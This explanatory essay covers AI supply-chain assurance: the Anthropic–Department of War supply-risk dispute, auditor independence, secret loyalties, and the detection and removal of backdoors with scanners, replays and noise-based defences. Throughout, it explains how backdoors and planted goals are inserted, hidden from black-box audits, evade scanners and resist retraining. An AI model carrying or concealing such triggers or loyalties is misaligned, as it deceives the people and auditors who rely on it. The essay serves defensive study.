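In 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, treated Anthropic's influence over its own model, Claude, as a security risk. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded a clause allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion. In March the department formally declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days. The government had never before applied that label to an American company, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

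The department's supporters argue that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that might restrict them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. It held that the defence secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

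Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for its safety restrictions. It said the department contradicted itself by wanting Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court that a government that disliked the model could simply not buy it. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In August a federal judge in California had set aside a parallel designation under another law. That judge found that the government had retaliated unlawfully, and saw the department's continued negotiations with Anthropic as inconsistent with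 a real fear of sabotage.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it up.

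An audit of Claude's training might have given the department evidence about whether anyone had planted something in the version it was using, but it could not have shown what Anthropic would put in the next version or settled the open disagreement about how the military may use the model. A buyer can limit concern about future versions by running fixed weights on its own machines, checking their hash, and treating every update as a new model that needs its own evidence.

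### Who audits the auditor

A company can mislead its auditors by showing them only what it wants them to see. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own samples of the logs, and that companies protect whistleblowers or even reward them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors are already allowed to do. At AAL-4, several teams that share no tools or staff would each check the company, so deceiving one team would not be enough.

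Auditors may also go easy on a developer that pays them, since a strict auditor could lose the next year's contract. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 upwards, they would require somebody other than the developer to pay. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The government would have the final say on its standards.

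Government oversight is a weakness if the government wants models to be secretly loyal to it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that every American institution now in a position to check advanced models for secret loyalties belongs to the executive branch. Officials there have good reason to look for loyalties to a foreign state or to a developer, but not for loyalties to themselves. They also have plenty of influence over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, and other departments control chip exports and antitrust cases. A company might even bias its model without being asked, in the hope of winning a contract. Anthropic, which refused the government's terms, told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

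Illinois's audit would help little here because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team with legal power to test the models that the government uses. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial versions, which many officials also use. If such tests became routine, a company under pressure to plant a loyalty in its model could reply that somebody would find it.

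That reply works only if the tests are good enough. In an experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, auditors found a planted goal when they had the weights and training data, but not when they could only query the model. Lamerton and Roger likewise found that audits without the weights rarely exposed a narrow loyalty. Congress's team would therefore need the training data and weights as well as the right to ask questions, for the military versions too. Kwon and colleagues also advise governments to buy models from several developers and to get their testing tools from someone else. These measures would hinder someone planting a backdoor from inside one company, but not a government that can put pressure on all the developers.

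## What testing still contributes

Suppose the bank gets everything that process evidence can offer. Independent auditors find nothing wrong with the company's recipe, a replay gives identical weights, and the delivered files have the right hash. The bank has good support for the first four of the five premises, but it still doesn't know how often the classifier judges loans correctly. To find out, it has to test the classifier on applications whose outcomes it knows.

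The bank also needs to test premise 5, that a faithful run of a clean, complete recipe yields no usable backdoor. Honest training often produces models that an attacker can exploit much as they would a backdoor. Process evidence can therefore replace at most one kind of testing, the search for planted triggers.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by 1 or −1 and adds up the results. If someone raises or lowers each pixel by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 1. But someone who knows the signs can choose the changes so that they all move the total in the same direction, which shifts it by 100. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier may put it in a different class. Such a picture is called an adversarial example, and random tests almost never find one.

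A natural trigger is a single pattern that works on many inputs, as a planted trigger does, although nobody put it there. Many other adversarial examples work only on the input they were made for. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) measured how strong natural triggers are in traffic-sign classifiers. Some classifiers were trained honestly and others had planted triggers, such as a small polygon on the sign. For each classifier, a program searched for the patch covering 5 to 15% of the sign that would cause the most misreadings. On the honestly trained classifiers, no such patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Patches of random noise rarely worked even 10% of the time. An attacker therefore has to search for a natural trigger,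 but can do so with just a copy of the model and no access to its training.

Some weaknesses of this kind don't require altered pixels. Reese and colleagues also trained a model to recognise about 60 kinds of site, such as airports and hospitals, in satellite images. Its error rate for military sites differed markedly in pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They imagine an army building a football pitch on its base to exploit a model that has learned to associate sports fields with schools. An auditor who checked the training of such a model for tampering would find nothing wrong.

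### How well scanners find planted triggers

TrojAI ran a contest in which teams submitted scanners and testers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. Some scanners looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was fast but worked poorly on large models. The more successful ones tried to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early scanner of this type, looks for the smallest change to images that would make the model assign them to each class. A planted trigger makes the model assign images to the class the attacker chose, so that class needs an unusually small change.

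There are too many possible trigger phrases to search exhaustively, so BAIT, the scanner that won TrojAI's language model rounds, searches for the planted response instead. For example, a model might have learned to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever the prompt contains the trigger. If the word "Michael" follows an ordinary question, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger, because those words always appeared together in the poisoned examples. BAIT tries every word in the model's vocabulary as the first word of the response, follows the most likely continuations, and flags the model if one sentence stays highly probable after many unrelated questions.

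The scanner BAIT had an average score of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. The score is the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Five older methods averaged 0.61. The backdoors in this test all made the model produce a fixed sentence after either one trigger phrase or two phrases in different parts of the prompt.

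The contest required the backdoors in its own language models to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' scanners got perfect scores on those models. Reese and colleagues then ran the four scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had made little difference. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may accept one that works half the time.

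Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that takes advantage of memorisation:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format. This tends to make a backdoored model repeat fragments of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from these fragments.
3. It ranks each string by how far it draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how predictable it makes the answer.

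The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoored models also respond to parts of it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it.

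Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the planted response varies, as it does when the trigger makes a model write insecure code. Triggers that are topics or attitudes are also difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested reliance on memorised text, using a model with a backdoor triggered by users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

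Both language model scanners need some access to the model's inner workings or its probabilities for each word. Scanners that use only the model's answers do much worse. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The method recovered the trigger in 10 of 142 attempts with Qwen-3 and in none of 200 with Gemma-3.

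False alarms limit what a buyer can do with a positive result. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans for backdoors in small add-ons that people download to change the style of an image generator. It caught 96.6% of the backdoored add-ons across seven attack settings, but only 80% for the hardest attack. It also wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. If a website had 10,000 add-ons and 10 of them had backdoors, the scanner would flag about 10 backdoored add-ons and 1,100 clean ones.

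A string that reliably makes a model misbehave may not be the trigger that was planted. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), most of the recovered triggers were garbled text with little resemblance to the planted ones, yet they worked almost as well. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), some highly effective strings are not planted backdoors. A buyer should reject the model in either case, but needs more evidence before accusing the supplier. In nine of the first twelve TrojAI rounds, at least half the teams misjudged the same 4 to 14% of clean models. Reese and colleagues suspected natural triggers, which nobody plants, but did not establish the cause.

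### Why good detection rates are compatible with the proofs

A detection rate applies only to the attacks in the test, and someone planting a backdoor can choose a different attack. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues found that a cloud provider could evade Neural Cleanse just by lowering the learning rate while training on the backdoored data. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues are about the best attack anyone could build. A scanner that catches every backdoor in a contest could still miss all the signature-based ones.

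There is also a deeper reason why experiments look more hopeful than the proofs. The backdoors in most tests of language model scanners come from poisoned data, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this route limits how well a planter can hide the trigger. The argument concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered:

1. The poisoner labels some examples according to the secret rule, and ordinary training on those examples installs the backdoor.
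2. Training has therefore learned the rule from the examples.
3. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.
4. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, as with a digital signature, then training can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

In experiments on four language models, Kaneko hid the trigger rule behind two kinds of secret key. With a simple key, the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction both improved as the number of examples grew, but with a cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance.

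The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer rarely has. It also doesn't cover a poisoner who designs both the text and the labels of the examples around the secret. But it suggests how scanners and process evidence can complement each other. Scanners are most promising against outsiders who poison public data, which replays and attested records can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors require control over the weights or the random numbers, and a replay with a certified seed can rule out tampering with either during the run.

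### Defences that need no detection

If the bank can't find a backdoor, it may still be able to stop one from working.

The simplest method is to add noise to the input. The bank could run the classifier on twenty copies of each loan application, vary the requested amount by up to $50 in each, and take the majority decision. A signature hidden in the last digits would almost never survive, so the doctored application would get the same decision as the original. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging over nearby inputs makes a model give close inputs nearly the same output, whoever trained it. The decisions stay accurate only if similar applications usually deserve similar decisions.

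This method also requires the bank to know how large a change the trigger makes. A planter who knows how much noise the bank adds can use a larger change, or encode the signature so that it survives small errors. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the decisions less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that if the company wants one particular person to get a loan, it can make the classifier approve every application that resembles that person's. All twenty copies would then get the same wrong answer, and the accuracy test would not show it because so few real applicants would be affected.

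Further training on clean data might overwrite the backdoor, but clean data contain no triggered inputs, so the training doesn't directly penalise the planted behaviour. Microsoft cites experiments by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the planter can make a network immune to gradient updates by building in enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. One way is to run three copies of a calculation and take the majority result, since the two unaltered copies outvote the altered one. Each component of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone, so the gradient is always zero and further training changes nothing. This redundancy adds only one layer and enlarges the network by at most a constant factor.

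A backdoor is easier to remove once a scanner has reconstructed a working trigger, because the trainer can teach the model to ignore that trigger. One TrojAI team used this method on text classifiers and reduced a backdoor's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. But Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

The method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues removes backdoors without first detecting them. Suppose the company supplies a model that recommends credit limits, and the right limit is close to a linear function of the applicant's details. The bank wants the limit for an application *x*\*, which may contain a trigger.

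1. The bank draws two random applications that lie on a straight line with *x*\*. It draws them so that each, taken alone, is a typical random application.
2. It asks the model for the limits of these two, but never for that of *x*\*.
3. It extends the straight line through the two answers back to *x*\*.
4. It repeats this with new random applications and takes the median.

If the two applications are 8 and 10 units from *x*\* and the answers are 26 and 32, the limit rises by 3 per unit, so the estimate for *x*\* is 26 − 8 × 3 = 2. The trigger has no effect because the model never receives it. The planter could corrupt the answers to some random applications, but an accuracy test limits how many, and the median stays accurate when only a minority of the estimates are bad.

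The drawback is lower precision. If each answer may be off by 0.1, the estimate above may be off by 0.9. For an application with *n* numbers, the error can grow in proportion to *n*. A second version of the method reduces this growth somewhat, provided that the noise in the true limits is random and nobody controls it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume nothing about the model that the bank can't test, but they make strong assumptions about the inputs and how they relate to the outcomes. The linear method needs inputs spread evenly over a region without holes or dents. They also have a method for relationships described by low-degree polynomials, but its errors grow much faster. Another method produces an entire clean model for yes-or-no questions that depend mainly on a few patterns in the input, as in a shallow decision tree. It uses the company's model only to identify which patterns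 matter, then calculates their weights from the bank's own data. They show that no secure method can work for every distribution of data. Real loan applications are not evenly spread, and nobody has shown that language fits any of these assumptions. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models.

### A hospital's assurance argument

A hospital wants a language model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. It downloads an open model with 7 billion weights whose developer has not published the training data. It then hires a contractor to fine-tune the model on 20,000 old letters that doctors have sorted. The hospital wants to be able to claim that nobody can use a secret trigger to change how the model sorts a letter.

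If each letter has 500 tokens and the contractor trains on each one three times, the fine-tuning covers 30 million tokens, about 1/200,000 of the main Olmo 3 dataset. The hospital can therefore afford to have a second company repeat all of the fine-tuning, using deterministic software on the same type of hardware.

| Premise | The hospital's claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fine-tuning | Nobody planted anything in the letters, their labels or the code | Process: signed hashes from the hospital's own archive, two-person approval of changes, a standard training program | Fairly good, unless a member of staff mislabelled letters on purpose |
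| 1, base model | Nobody planted anything in the downloaded weights | Process: the developer's signature. Product: a scan | Unsupported |
| 2 | The recipe lists every input | Process: hashes of the base model, data and software; a seed that the contractor could not choose; a matching replay | Good, apart from any flaw in software that both companies used |
| 3 | The contractor followed the recipe | Process: a full replay by the second company | Good, if the two companies do not collude |
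| 4 | The hospital received the resulting weights | Process: a comparison of hashes, repeated when the model is loaded | Good |
| 5 | Honest training left no trigger that anyone can use | Product: searches for small changes to letters that alter the result | Partial |

The hospital also needs to test the model on letters the contractor has never seen, to find out whether it sorts them accurately enough to be useful.

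These methods can't rule out a backdoor in the base model. The developer's signature doesn't show what is in the weights, and a replay of the fine-tuning starts from those weights, so it would reproduce any backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

Some scanners also miss backdoors that were already in the base model, because they examine only what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that compares a model's weight changes with those of clean models. It flagged every backdoored model in its tests, but at first it also flagged two of six clean ones because their trainers had used a lower learning rate. Correcting for the size of the changes removed those false alarms. The hospital could use this scanner to check the contractor's fine-tuning, but not the base model.

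A scanner like Microsoft's can examine the base model itself. Suppose the hospital initially puts the chance that the base model has a backdoor at 1%. If any backdoor would be of the kind that the scanner catches in 36 of 41 cases, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If the attacker would have built a signature checker into the weights, a clean result leaves the chance at 1%.

### If others can rebuild the base model

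Now suppose the hospital picks a base model like Open-1B, whose developers have published everything needed to rebuild it exactly. If independent replays cover every update, they support premises 2 to 4 for the base model as well as for the fine-tuning.

Premise 1 is still open, but the hospital now knows that a backdoor would have to come from the published data, the code or the starting weights. The code is short enough to read, and a certified seed can account for the starting weights. That leaves the data, which could still include a few hundred poisoned documents. But if the poisoner changed only the examples' labels, Kaneko's theorem rules out a cryptographic trigger.

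The published data also make a scanner's results easier to interpret. If a scanner reports a suspicious string, the hospital can search the dataset for it. A few hundred documents in which the string comes before gibberish would be strong evidence of poisoning. Finding no such documents would make it more likely that the trigger arose without poisoning, but wouldn't prove it, because the strings scanners recover often look nothing like the planted ones.

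To get this evidence, the hospital would have to accept a weaker model. Open-1B is much smaller than the model it would replace, and the hospital would have to rely on other people's replays of its training. Olmo 3 is more capable, but rerunning its training would not reproduce it exactly, so a small deliberate edit could pass as a rounding difference. A small model may be good enough to sort letters into two piles. For a harder task, such as suggesting a diagnosis, the hospital might have to choose between the model that performs best and the one whose origins it can check.
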